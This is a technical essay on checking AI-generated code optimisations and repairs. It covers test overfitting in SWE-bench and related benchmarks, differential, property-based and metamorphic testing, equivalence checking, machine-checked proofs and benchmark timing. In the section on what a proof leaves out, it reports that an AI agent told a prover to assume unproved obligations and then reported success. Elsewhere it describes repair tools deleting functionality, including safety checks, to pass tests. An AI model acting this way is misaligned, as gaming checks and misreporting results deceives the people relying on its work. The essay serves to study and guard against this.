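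Of the 110 GenProg patches that gave the right output on every test, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Its patches passed the tests for 27 bugs and were correct for 3, while GenProg's passed for 18 and were correct for 2. Some of the deletions removed safety checks and opened new security holes.

A repair tool can get past the tests by deleting a feature. This is more worrying when the goal is speed, because deleting a feature usually makes the program faster as well, so removing one that the tests barely touch raises the score.

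A stronger test suite can leave a search with no passing patch. When Qi and colleagues reran GenProg's failed cases with corrected scripts and extra tests, it produced no patches. They suggest that the correct repairs may have been outside the changes GenProg could make, or that its search may have had nothing to guide it, since most of the broken programs already failed only one test. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports a similar result on 224 Java bugs. Automatically generated tests changed which patch the system produced, but they were not effective at turning a wrong patch into a correct one.

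In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also from 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues objected that earlier studies had used the same tests to guide a repair and to judge it, so they judged repairs with a separate suite. They found that on programs that already passed most of their tests, the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. Novice programmers also overfitted to the tests, and the tools did no worse than the novices. The first result is worrying for optimisation, where the starting program normally passes every test and a candidate can only match its correctness or do worse.

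The same weakness turned up in benchmarks for code written by language models. EvalPlus (Liu and colleagues, 2023) added tests to HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of short Python exercises. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a resulting drop in pass rates of 15–20%. Short exercises are an easy case for adding tests, though, because each has a reference solution that supplies the expected output for any new input, and a test needs little more than a function call.

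### SWE-ABS

In SWE-bench, a harder benchmark, a coding agent gets a real issue from an open-source Python project and has to write a patch for it. The tests come from the developers' own fix, and the agent doesn't see them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that software engineers screened for quality in 2024.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) set out to find how many wrong patches those tests let through. EvalPlus had relied on volume, with 80 times as many tests as before, whereas SWE-ABS uses a two-stage process to aim its new tests at particular gaps.

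The first stage raises coverage. An LLM reads the issue, the developers' fix and the original tests, and writes more tests. It then revises any that depend on details of that one fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, program slicing finds the lines in the same function or class that supply values to the changed lines or use values from them. The LLM then writes tests to run any of those lines that the existing tests missed.

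The second stage is mutation testing with mutants that are harder to detect. The LLM writes patches that are wrong but still pass the tests. Three LLMs vote on whether each patch is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the developers' fix. On a sample of 100, the vote on behaviour matched human judgement 98% of the time. For each wrong patch that survives the first-stage tests, the LLM writes a test that the developers' fix passes and the wrong patch fails. If a patch equivalent to the fix fails a test, the LLM loosens that test.

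One such mutant concerned a file format for astronomical data in which the word "NO", in any mix of upper and lower case, marks a missing value. The mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No". It passed every existing test because no test included "No".

A task from the web framework Django shows how the method works on patches from real agents. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to the PostgreSQL command-line client. The new code had to put the password in an environment variable, which can hold only text, so the developers' fix first converts the password to text. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed. They failed a new test that used a number as the password. More line coverage would not have helped, because the original test already ran the line with the missing conversion.

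It's debatable whether those 25 patches should have failed. Yu and colleagues' summary of the request doesn't mention numeric passwords, but SWE-ABS fails the patches because the developers' fix handles such passwords.

Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% of tasks solved to 62.2%, and from first place to fifth. Two of the authors examined 100 of the rejected patches and found faulty logic in 47 and an incomplete fix in 35. These agents had never seen the tests used to evaluate them. An optimisation loop selects programs by their test results, so the share of wrong programs among those that pass could well be higher.

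The contribution of each stage fits the older findings on coverage. The LLM's first batch of tests caught a previously passing patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Running the lines those tests missed added 8 tasks, and the mutation stage added another 53, for a total of 251.

A model wrote the new tests, so some of the rejections could be false. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 on which the new tests enforced some detail of the developers' fix. In one of them, the fix to the testing tool pytest happened to shorten displayed values to 42 characters, and a new test failed any patch that displayed more. The team corrected the tests for all 53 tasks, and the headline figures use the corrected tests. Leaving those tasks out still gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%, and the average agent's score falls by 11.2 points instead of 14.6.

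Yu and colleagues report the 53 tasks as an error rate of 10.6%, but this is a share of tasks and does not measure how many of the rejected patches were correct. The people who did the checking had also built the method. The safest reading is that 15–20% of the passing patches differ from the developers' fix in ways a stricter test can detect, and that most of those differences are real mistakes.

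### How other methods compare

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier attempt with the same lead author, also used an LLM to write tests for SWE-bench. EvalPlus could make a new input by removing or repeating an item in a list, but a test for a large project has to go in the right file and load the right dependencies, so UTBoost first has the LLM find where the test belongs. Its oracle requires the developers' fix and the agent's patch to get the same results on every new test, and people review any disagreement.

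In one task, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing data. The original test had values missing from both x and y. One agent's patch failed a new test with values missing only from x. UTBoost found insufficient tests on 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but it can only find them on tasks where some agent has already passed the original tests.

Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the benchmark's evaluator. The code that reads the test logs mishandled results that ran over two lines, and sometimes recorded a descriptive comment as the name of a test. These errors affected 271 of the 500 tasks. Correcting them, without strengthening any tests, exposed 79 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as passes.

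Li and colleagues took a third approach with a system called PROBE. Like SWE-ABS, it alters the developers' fix to make wrong variants, then writes tests to catch the variants that pass the existing tests. PROBE is stricter than SWE-ABS about which tests it keeps. The developers' fix must pass the test, and at least one wrong variant must fail it. The fix must still pass after harmless rewrites, such as renaming variables or turning one kind of loop into another. An LLM then screens out tests that seem tied to the implementation. The checks for implementation-tied tests discarded 23% of the candidates.

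At least one variant passed all the original tests on 385 of the 500 tasks (77%). Nearly all of these tasks had passing variants written by an LLM. The standard operators of mutation testing, such as swapping "and" for "or", produced passing variants on only 50 tasks. A good score on standard mutants is therefore weak evidence that a suite can catch the plausible mistakes an LLM-driven search tends to produce.

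Li and colleagues also sorted a sample of 77 tasks by what had gone wrong with the tests:

| Gap in the tests | Share | Example from Django |
|---|---|---|
| Too few inputs | 56% | Tries one security setting and none of the others |
| Untested path through the fix | 19% | Tries a custom option but never the default |
| Check too weak | 17% | Compares contents but not the type of object |
| Missing surroundings | 8% | Never runs with the password variable already set |

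The last example comes from the same password task that SWE-ABS used, but it shows a different gap from the numeric password. Two research groups examined the same small test, and each found a gap that the other did not report.

The three methods give very different estimates for TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, which solved 78.8% of tasks under the original tests:

| Added tests | Run by | Average fall across agents | TRAE's new score |
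|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | SWE-ABS team, 30 agents | 0.7 points | 77.8% |
| UTBoost | Li and colleagues, 10 agents | 2.4 points | 75.6% |
| PROBE | Li and colleagues, 10 agents | 6.6 points | 72.4% |
| SWE-ABS | SWE-ABS team, 30 agents | 14.6 points | 62.2% |

Part of the gap between PROBE and SWE-ABS may come from correct patches that SWE-ABS rejects, and part from wrong patches that PROBE misses. There is some evidence that PROBE misses wrong patches. On the same ten agents, PROBE rejected 329 patches and UTBoost rejected 129, but only 14 patches were on both lists. If PROBE had found most of the wrong patches, it would have caught far more of those that UTBoost found. PROBE's rejections look sound, since a manual check of 66 found only one doubtful case. So TRAE's true score is probably below 72.4%, unless the original tests also rejected many of its correct patches.

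### Tests that reject correct programs

The original tests rejected correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that were too strict. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required one particular implementation. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description didn't mention.

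One test for the code checker pylint imported a function called get_annotation. The developers had made up that name for their own fix and it wasn't in the task description, so a patch that solved the problem with a differently named function failed. Another task, from the algebra library SymPy, described one bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model struggled with, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed.

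Some models passed such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task required an edit_only parameter that its description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. A pass on an unfairly strict test may therefore be a sign that the model has memorised the answer.

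OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which it later audited too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models went from solving 23.3% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision; 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were judged broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

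Some tests were too strict or enforced requirements that the description left out, while others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Some descriptions were also misleading. The engineers named weak tests as the most common problem on 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI agents did so on only 4.1%.

Both figures look low beside the SWE-ABS result. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the tests SWE-ABS added rejected at least one previously passing patch on 97, or 65%. This measures something different, since a task's tests can accept a bad patch without the task being broken. But OpenAI's filter probably also missed many weak tests. Reviewers saw only the tasks it flagged, and it relied partly on records of failed attempts, which weak tests don't cause.

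A team that reuses its own test suite for optimisation can expect both kinds of fault. A test that loads an internal function by name or compares the exact text of a message will fail a candidate that reorganises the code, even if no user could tell the difference. To find such tests before the search starts, the team can run the suite on two or three correct versions that engineers have built in different ways, and review any test that fails one of them.

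### What a clean pass is worth

Under the right conditions, passing tests does put a number on reliability. Suppose a candidate gives a wrong answer on a share q of real queries, and the shop tests it on n queries drawn independently and at random from real use. The chance that it passes all of them is

(1 − q)ⁿ

A candidate with a failure rate of q = 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing all n = 300 tests. So if a candidate passes 300 such tests, the shop can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no more than about 1%. This bound is approximately 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high, since a shop with a million queries a day would give 10,000 wrong answers daily.

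The calculation does not work for hand-picked tests, because their mix of cases does not reflect the mix in production. These tests concentrate on edge cases and past bugs, and they may well catch more mistakes than 300 random queries would, but they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. Random tests also prove less when they resemble each other. Three hundred queries from one customer's afternoon provide far less evidence than 300 independent ones.

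Selecting from many candidates also invalidates a bound calculated for a single candidate. Suppose a search produces 1,000 wrong candidates that each fail on 2% of queries. Each has only a 0.23% chance of passing 300 random tests, but if their failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 90%. A bound that covers all 1,000 candidates at once must allow each a 0.005% chance of passing instead of 5%. With that bound, 300 clean passes support a failure rate of no more than 3.2%.

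Even that correction is valid only if the candidates don't depend on the tests. When scores on the same 300 queries guide the search, the candidates do depend on them, and the formula gives no guarantee because the winning candidate may have memorised the queries.

A second calculation starts from the mix of candidates. Suppose that 10% of candidates are correct and faster than the baseline, 5% are wrong and faster, and the tests miss a fifth of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, the evaluator then accepts 100 correct programs and 10 wrong ones as improvements. The share of wrong programs among those it accepts is

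10 / (100 + 10) = 9.1%

This 9.1% can be compared with the 19.8% from SWE-ABS, because both are shares of accepted programs. The "fifth" in the example is instead the share of wrong programs that the tests fail to catch.

If tests that accept some wrong programs are also too strict, they waste time and raise the share of accepted programs that are wrong. If they reject half of the 100 correct programs, the evaluator accepts 50 correct and 10 wrong ones, and the wrong share rises to 17%.

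The loop also favours the fastest of the accepted programs, and wrong ones often run faster. With an invented but plausible spread of speeds, the 110 accepted programs might look like this:

| Speed | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gain | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| At least 1.5× | 30 | 8 | 21% |
| At least 2× | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| At least 3× | 1 | 3 | 75% |

Now suppose the team improves its tests until they miss only one wrong program in 50, whether the program is fast or slow. The share of accepted programs that are wrong drops to 1%, but among those with a speedup of 3× or more it is still 23%.

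## Checking correctness beyond example tests

Adding more example tests helps, but someone still has to think of each case. Stronger methods generate cases automatically or analyse all cases at once, but they take more compute per candidate.

The online shop's search service is a useful test case for these checks. It gives each of 10,000 products a relevance score and shows the ten best. Programmers call this a top-k function, here with k = 10. The existing function sorts all 10,000 scores and returns the first ten products. A much faster candidate splits the list into 100 blocks of 100, keeps the four best products from each block and sorts only those 400. It runs the existing function for lists of up to 1,000 products.

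This candidate is wrong whenever five or more of the ten best products share a block. It passes all the shop's example tests, which use short lists and one long list in random order. But the real catalogue lists similar products side by side, so a search for kettles can lose six of its ten best matches.

### Comparing with the original program

Differential testing runs the original and the candidate on the same generated inputs and compares the outputs, using the original as the test oracle. Each input requires one run of each program, so testing a fast function on a few thousand inputs takes seconds.

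In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) used differential fuzzing to check 3,538 rewrites of short Python programs. They asked six LLMs to make the programs faster or simpler, and to leave the code alone if they couldn't do so safely. They then ran each rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Depending on the model, 19–35% of the rewrites gave a different output from the original on at least one input. Of these faulty rewrites, 22% passed the programs' existing tests. If all the other rewrites also passed, about 7% of those that passed were wrong.

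Those models are old now (GPT-4o did best), but newer ones have the same problem on harder tasks. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used LLM auditors to search for inputs on which Claude Opus 4.8's passing patches on SWE-bench Verified behave differently from the developers' own fixes. The auditors found such inputs for about 32% of the patches.

How much a passing test shows depends on its inputs. If the shop's generator shuffles the products, the chance that five or more of the best ten share a block is about one in 450,000. Even 2,000 shuffled lists have only a 0.4% chance of exposing the bug, while a recorded kettle query in catalogue order would probably expose it immediately. Input sizes that aren't multiples of the block size also help, because code that works in blocks often mishandles the leftover items. *Effect of Abstractions and Prompting Strategies on LLM-Guided High-Performance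 Optimizations* (2026) relied on benchmark inputs of this kind, chosen for common block sizes, though it acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee equivalence.

The generator also needs rules that define which inputs are valid. In Dristi and Dwyer's study, GPT-4 produced these rules and people checked them by hand. *DIFUZZI* (2026), a tool from the same line of work, automates much of the set-up.

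### Properties and metamorphic relations

Property-based testing checks each output against general rules instead of a second program's answer. For top-k on a list of at least ten products, three rules are enough:

1. The function returns ten different products from the list.
2. Their scores are in descending order.
3. No product left out scores higher than one returned.

Any output that obeys all three rules is correct, even if it orders equal items differently from the original. Checking the rules takes little more than one pass through the list, which is less computation than running the old sort. When an input produces output that breaks a rule, the tool usually shrinks it to a smaller input that still causes the failure, which makes the bug easier to find.

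The candidate breaks rule 3 on any long sorted list. But these tools tend to generate short lists, and the candidate runs the old code on those, so an engineer has to ask for long ones. The rules also have to be complete. Without rule 3, a function that takes the first ten products in the catalogue and sorts them would pass.

LLMs can write property-based tests. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) tried this on ten programs, including compilers and databases, and found 65 new bugs that the maintainers confirmed. The LLM took most of its properties from the documentation, so undocumented behaviour was probably tested less. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) compared property-based tests with hand-picked examples on 16 exercises and recommend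 combining the two.

Some outputs, such as the delivery route for 300 vans, are hard to check even with rules. Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by running the same program twice. It changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and checks for that effect. Here are three such relations for top-k, starting from a shuffled list without ties, with a second faulty version for comparison:

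| Change to the input | Required result | Keeps four per block | Returns the ten lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the list | Same ten scores | fails | passes |
| Double every score | Same ten products | passes | passes |
| Add a product that scores below all the others | Same ten products | passes | fails |

Sorting the list moves the ten best products into one block, so this relation exposes the bug even when the generator produces only shuffled lists. A pass shows only that the program's outputs are consistent with each other, which can also be true of a wrong program. The relation also has to hold in floating-point arithmetic. Doubling a score is normally exact, but adding a constant to every score can round two different scores to the same value.

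### Fuzzing with memory and race detectors

A coverage-guided fuzzer mutates inputs at random and keeps those that run new parts of the program. It would soon find a list long enough to reach the block routine. Fuzzers mostly look for crashes, so engineers pair them with detectors. A memory detector reports any access outside the memory allocated to the program. A race detector reports when two threads use the same memory without coordination and at least one writes to it.

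Suppose another candidate always reads 100 scores per block. In a list of 10,050 products, the last block has only 50 scores, so the candidate reads 50 values past the end of the list. If that memory happens to hold zeros, the output is correct and every comparison passes, but a memory-error detector reports the error on the first such list.

Fuzzing is much less useful for the version that keeps four per block. That version never crashes, and coverage does little to steer the fuzzer towards lists with the best products together, because a shuffled list runs the same code. Adding rule 3 as a check would help only if the fuzzer happened to generate such a list.

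Fuzzing and property-based tests find different bugs. On compilers, the multi-domain study's property-based tests found 4 crashes and the fuzzer MetaMut found 23, with none in common. Detectors often slow a program several times over, and a serious fuzzing campaign runs for hours, so it makes sense to run long campaigns only on the final candidates.

### Checking every input within a bound

Equivalence checking turns both programs into formulas with the inputs as unknowns, then uses a solver to search for input values that make the outputs differ. If the solver proves that none exist, the programs agree on every input the formulas cover. Bounded checking keeps the formulas manageable by limiting the size of the input or the number of times a loop runs.

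For top-k, an engineer might scale the problem down to six scores in blocks of three, with k = 2 and only one score kept from each block. The solver could then return the list 5, 4, 1, 3, 2, 0 as a counterexample, because the candidate picks 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 4. The engineer also has to lower the 1,000-product threshold for using the block routine. Otherwise the solver compares the old code with itself and reports that the two programs are equivalent.

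Compiler engineers use a related method called translation validation. They check each rewrite that a compiler makes, which is easier than proving the whole compiler correct. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, compared the solver-based validator Alive2 with their own system, Trivet. In Trivet an LLM writes a proof and Lean, a proof-checking language, verifies it. These are the results on 30 valid rewrites of loop-free code with fixed-size integers:

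| Rewrites | Alive2 | Trivet |
|---|---|---|
| 15 easy | All proved, under 1 second each | All proved, about 8 minutes each |
| 15 hard | 5 proved within two hours | All proved, 3 to 21 minutes each |

Alive2 could not verify one rewrite that relies on the fact that dividing a whole number x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y never gives more than x. This is obvious from the algebra, but the solver had to treat it as circuits of 32-bit arithmetic. Alive2 also checks only a fixed number of passes through a loop. Trivet can cover any number, but so far it handles only integer code and one simple form of loop.

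Researchers have also built equivalence checkers for GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents the first, Volta, which compares one kernel with another, and reports using it to verify kernels optimised by people, compilers and LLMs. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) presents Dirigo, which can compare a kernel with code in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. Dirigo picks one position in the output and uses a solver to check whether the two programs agree there for all possible inputs. Checking a few positions is usually enough, because most bugs affect many of them.

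Biberstein and colleagues ran Dirigo on 6,988 AI-written programs with GPU kernels that had all passed a differential test on random inputs. Dirigo found that 600 were wrong, and it caught 97% of these within two minutes. It ran out of time on 1,175 programs and couldn't handle another 1,872, so the 600 are 15% of those it could assess. NVIDIA's detector flagged 292 of the 374 programs with memory and synchronisation errors, but only 3 of the 226 that computed the wrong result.

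One of these kernels left out the last step of a sum, so it added up only half of the numbers. Random inputs nearly always produced large negative sums, which the next operation turned into values near zero. Across 400,000 sampled outputs, the error never exceeded 0.0005, far below the test's tolerance of 0.01.

Dirigo confirmed 1,646 programs at every output position. It treats decimals as exact and only works on programs that follow the same path whatever the data, so it can't check a top-k function that branches on its scores.

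### Proof for every input

A full proof covers inputs of any size. For top-k, it would show that the three rules, adjusted for lists shorter than k, hold for every list and every k. An attempt to prove the faulty candidate correct fails at the step showing that each of the ten best products is kept from its block. This suggests keeping ten products per block. If a product is not among its block's ten best, at least ten others in that block score as high or higher, so the final list doesn't need it. The repaired version sorts 1,000 products instead of 400, so it is slower than the faulty version but probably still faster than the original.

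Until recently, writing such proofs took experts months. Several 2026 projects had AI agents write them for GPU kernels.

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finished kernel. A fixed translator describes the kernel in Lean, agents write proofs that it matches its PyTorch original, and Lean checks the proofs. GLM 5.3 proved the match for 10 of 12 single-operation kernels, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved it for all five kernels that combined several operations. The system rejected all 42 kernels that the researchers had deliberately broken.

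Zhang and colleagues also tried ten kernels from widely used open-source projects. Nine passed, most after adaptations that slightly changed their meaning, such as treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. In the tenth, one thread read a value that another might be overwriting. The kernel then discarded the value, so comparing outputs could not have revealed the problem.

LARK treats numbers as exact and leaves rounding to tests. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) works with the 32-bit numbers that GPUs use. With Claude Opus 5, its system proved that the generated kernels computed the right function on all 30 problems, and proved memory and thread safety on 22. The proofs of function apply to a sequential translation of each kernel, so they rely on the translator being correct.

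In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) had agents write kernels in Kuiper, a language with built-in verification. They report verified solutions to all 100 basic tasks in the KernelBench benchmark, though they assumed a few technical lemmas without proof. Most of the effort went into reusable components, after which a new kernel took 60 to 150 lines.

These proofs still take too many tokens to run on every candidate. Opus 5.5 read an average of 107 million tokens for each of its five LARK proofs. At that rate, proving every candidate in a search of 6,000 would take over 600 billion. A team can use checks that need less compute during the search, then prove a finalist.

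### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong or incomplete. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified, with 49,280 machine-checked proof obligations. In one encryption scheme, a routine always packed two bits into each number, which was right only for the smallest setting. In a secure connection protocol, the agent swapped two fields when deriving a key. Both programs passed every proof because the proofs for those parts covered only run-time errors such as overflow. Standard test data exposed the first bug, and connecting to an independent implementation exposed the second.

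The agents also tried to get around the prover. When one could not prove some obligations, it told the prover to assume them and then reported success. An evaluator should therefore reject proofs that contain unapproved assumptions, as LARK does by allowing only Lean's standard axioms. The evaluator should also keep the specification where the agent cannot edit it.

Even a complete specification describes only a model of the machine. Philipp's proofs concern the source code, so a compiler bug could still produce a faulty program. LARK relies on its description of the GPU, which the researchers compared with real hardware. It also relies on a Lean description of each PyTorch operation, written by an agent and supported by tests.

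None of these proofs covers speed. Martínez and Sorensen's kernels are correct but not yet competitive with hand-tuned ones, so an evaluator still has to benchmark verified candidates.

### Deciding what counts as the same output

Computers round decimals, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A faster scoring routine that adds numbers in a different order may therefore swap the tenth and eleventh products when their scores are nearly tied. A test that requires the same top ten products would wrongly reject that routine.

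A better check allows for the rounding. Let t be the tenth-best score in the original program, and suppose the new scores differ from the old ones by at most δ. Ten products have old scores of at least t, so their new scores are at least t − δ. Every product in the new top ten must then have a new score of at least t − δ, and so an old score of at least

t − 2δ

The evaluator can accept any ten products that meet this limit. It still rejects the version that loses good kettles, unless their replacements score almost as well. A tolerance picked without such reasoning can be useless. For example, Martínez and Sorensen found a KernelBench task whose tolerance was so wide that an output of all zeros passed.

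The specification also has to cover special values such as NaN ("not a number"), the result of dividing zero by zero, because functions handle them differently. In one of Browne and colleagues' problems, the reference passed any NaN on to the result, while GPT-5.6 Terra's kernel used a maximum function that ignores NaN. The checker rejected the kernel in all five rounds, although the kernel and the reference agree on all ordinary numbers. The shop has to decide whether to treat a NaN score as an error, rank it last or rule it out as an input.

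**Nondeterminism.** A program that uses several threads or random numbers may give different answers on identical inputs. Fixing the random seeds removes some of this variation. Comparing repeated runs of the original program shows how much remains, and the evaluator should allow a candidate at least that much. Repeating a test is a poor way to find race conditions, though, because 20 repeats have only a 2% chance of catching one that affects one run in a thousand.

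**Side effects.** A top-k function might return the right ten products but reorder the caller's list, which breaks any later code that relies on the original order. The evaluator has to compare the inputs after each call, along with any files, database writes and error messages that other programs depend on. Equivalence checkers may miss these changes because some, such as Dirigo, check only the output.

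Differential testing counts a fix to a bug in the original program as a mismatch. For example, if the original crashes when k is larger than the list, a candidate that returns the whole list is an improvement, but its output doesn't match. Translation validators handle this with a one-way rule called refinement, which requires the new program to give the same answer wherever the original's answer is well defined and lets it do anything where the original's behaviour is undefined.

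A team can specify which inputs are valid and require a candidate to match the original code only on those. A person should approve each exclusion, because a candidate can be wrong on every excluded input and still pass. If the team fixes a bug in the original before the search starts, it doesn't need to exclude the inputs that trigger it.

### Whether the specification is now the main cost

As AI systems write more of the proofs, people spend more of their time on specifications. Philipp estimates that a junior developer needed about six weeks to write one encryption scheme and prove it free of run-time errors, while supervising an agent on a comparable job took about six hours. Much of the supervisor's remaining work is checking the specification against the published standard. *AuXSpec* (2026) calls specification a fundamental barrier to producing verified code at scale.

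The strongest evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who gave Claude Opus 4.8 the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified under different conditions. They repeated the specification runs with three verification tools:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No specification | 85.0% |
| Model writes its own specification and verifies its code against it | 83.8–85.6% |
| Model receives a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

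Some of the gain came from the specification revealing which functions to change, but the specification still added 6.9 points more than that information alone. When the model wrote specifications itself, LLM auditors accepted only 56%. Most of the rejected specifications covered only part of the required behaviour.

Optimisation is easier to check than bug fixing because the original program already specifies most of what the new one must do. Zhang and colleagues had a PyTorch program to compare each kernel with, and Liao and colleagues had the code from before each rewrite. The proof probably still takes more work than the specification, at least in computing time. People mainly have to write down the permitted differences, such as ties, rounding, invalid inputs and side effects. This might take half a page for the top-k function, but it could take longer than the optimisation search for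 an old billing system whose customers depend on its quirks.

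## Measuring speed and resource use when the best result is selected

Once a candidate passes its correctness checks, the evaluator times it. A program's running time varies slightly between runs, even with the same input. A search that keeps the fastest of thousands of candidates therefore tends to keep those that happened to run faster than usual when they were timed.

### Why timings differ

| Cause | Effect | What helps |
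|---|---|---|
| Clock changes | The processor speeds up when cool and slows down when hot | Fix the clock frequency |
| Caches | A second run finds its data already in fast memory | Start both programs from the same state |
| Warm-up | The first calls load libraries and compile code | Discard the first runs |
| Memory layout | Code and data land at addresses that suit the hardware more or less well | Vary the layout between builds |
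| Other jobs | They take processor time and memory bandwidth | Reserve processor cores |

Averaging over many runs reduces random noise but doesn't remove bias, which shifts every timing of a program in the same direction. In *Producing wrong data without doing anything obviously wrong!* (2009), Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues showed that a seemingly harmless detail of the setup can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. One example was the total size of the environment variables, the text settings that an operating system passes to each program. Making them longer moves the program's data to slightly different memory addresses, which could determine whether a higher compiler optimisation level appeared to help at all. The researchers called this kind of bias "significant and commonplace".

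Code layout also affects speed on newer processors. *An Attempt to Catch Up with JIT Compilers* (2025) inserted unexecuted code into a set of benchmark programs, and their speed changed by up to 5% in either direction. Every candidate in an optimisation search has its own layout, so a 3% gain may come entirely from the layout and disappear with the next edit.

Warm-up can produce false patterns too. *From Roofline to Ruggedness* (2026) measured how a graphics processor reads a matrix at 32,768 combinations of sizes. When the measurements were run in sequence, the results seemed to depend on a dimension that this matrix doesn't have (a correlation of −0.66), because the processor was still warming up as that dimension grew. After a few warm-up runs were added and the order was shuffled, the correlation was −0.005.

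Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, re-timed 1,538 tasks from four benchmarks of efficient code. Each task has a standard solution and a supposedly faster one, and two of the benchmarks had timed each program only once. With 30 runs of each, the "faster" version was significantly faster on 94 tasks, or 6.11%. This isn't far above chance, since a test at the 5% level would flag about 38 of 1,538 identical pairs as faster if it was two-sided, or 77 if it was one-sided. In a sample of 308 of the remaining tasks, 99 of the "faster" versions contained no meaningful change. The other 209 had plausible improvements, but the test inputs were too easy to show them.

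### A measurement protocol

1. Reserve processor cores and memory, fix the clock frequency and run nothing else there. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, gave each evaluation four virtual cores of its own and the memory nearest to them. Their scores varied by less than 0.5% between repeated evaluations.
2. Time the baseline and the candidate on the same machine. *Measuring Tabular Data Formats Cold* (2026) cites earlier work in which nominally identical machines differed enough to change conclusions. A search that spreads its evaluations over hundreds of machines would otherwise favour candidates that land on the fast ones.
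3. Warm up. Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Opt*, call the program at least five times and begin measuring once the last four timings vary by less than 8%, or after twelve calls. (A command-line tool that starts afresh for every user needs cold timings as well.)
4. Interleave runs of the baseline and the candidate in random order, so that a machine that slowly heats up affects both.
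5. Start a new process for each run, and rebuild the program several times. *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals* (2020) argues that repeating executions isn't enough when compiling and linking also affect speed.
6. Report the ratio of the two times with a confidence interval.
7. Submit the unchanged baseline as a candidate.

Interleaving can give biased results if one program leaves the machine in a different state than the other does, for example with a hotter chip. *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* (2026) proves that designs with a constant block size, such as random order within pairs, can then stay biased however many runs they include. In a shuffled pair, the second run always follows the other program, and the first run does so half the time, depending on how the previous pair ended. Each program therefore follows the other in 75% of its runs,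 and the heat affects the cooler-running program more. Shuffling the whole list of runs once brings this share close to 50% for both programs. A pause or a restart between runs also helps.

Comparing the baseline with itself tests the whole setup. At the 5% significance level, about one comparison in twenty should show a difference, and many more than that suggests the setup favours one position. These comparisons also show how much noise to expect. Some of the copies should contain an unused function, to show how much code layout alone changes the running time.

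### Minimum, median or high percentile

Interrupts and other jobs only add time, so the fastest of several runs is close to the undisturbed time. Google Cloud recommends this best-of-N approach for reducing noise. It suits short, deterministic programs during the search, provided the baseline and the candidate get the same number of runs, since the minimum tends to fall as runs are added. But it can favour a program that is only occasionally fast. A candidate that takes 60 milliseconds once in ten runs and 110 otherwise would usually beat a baseline that always takes 100. *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) calls it a common error to replace all the timings with a single minimum, mean or maximum.

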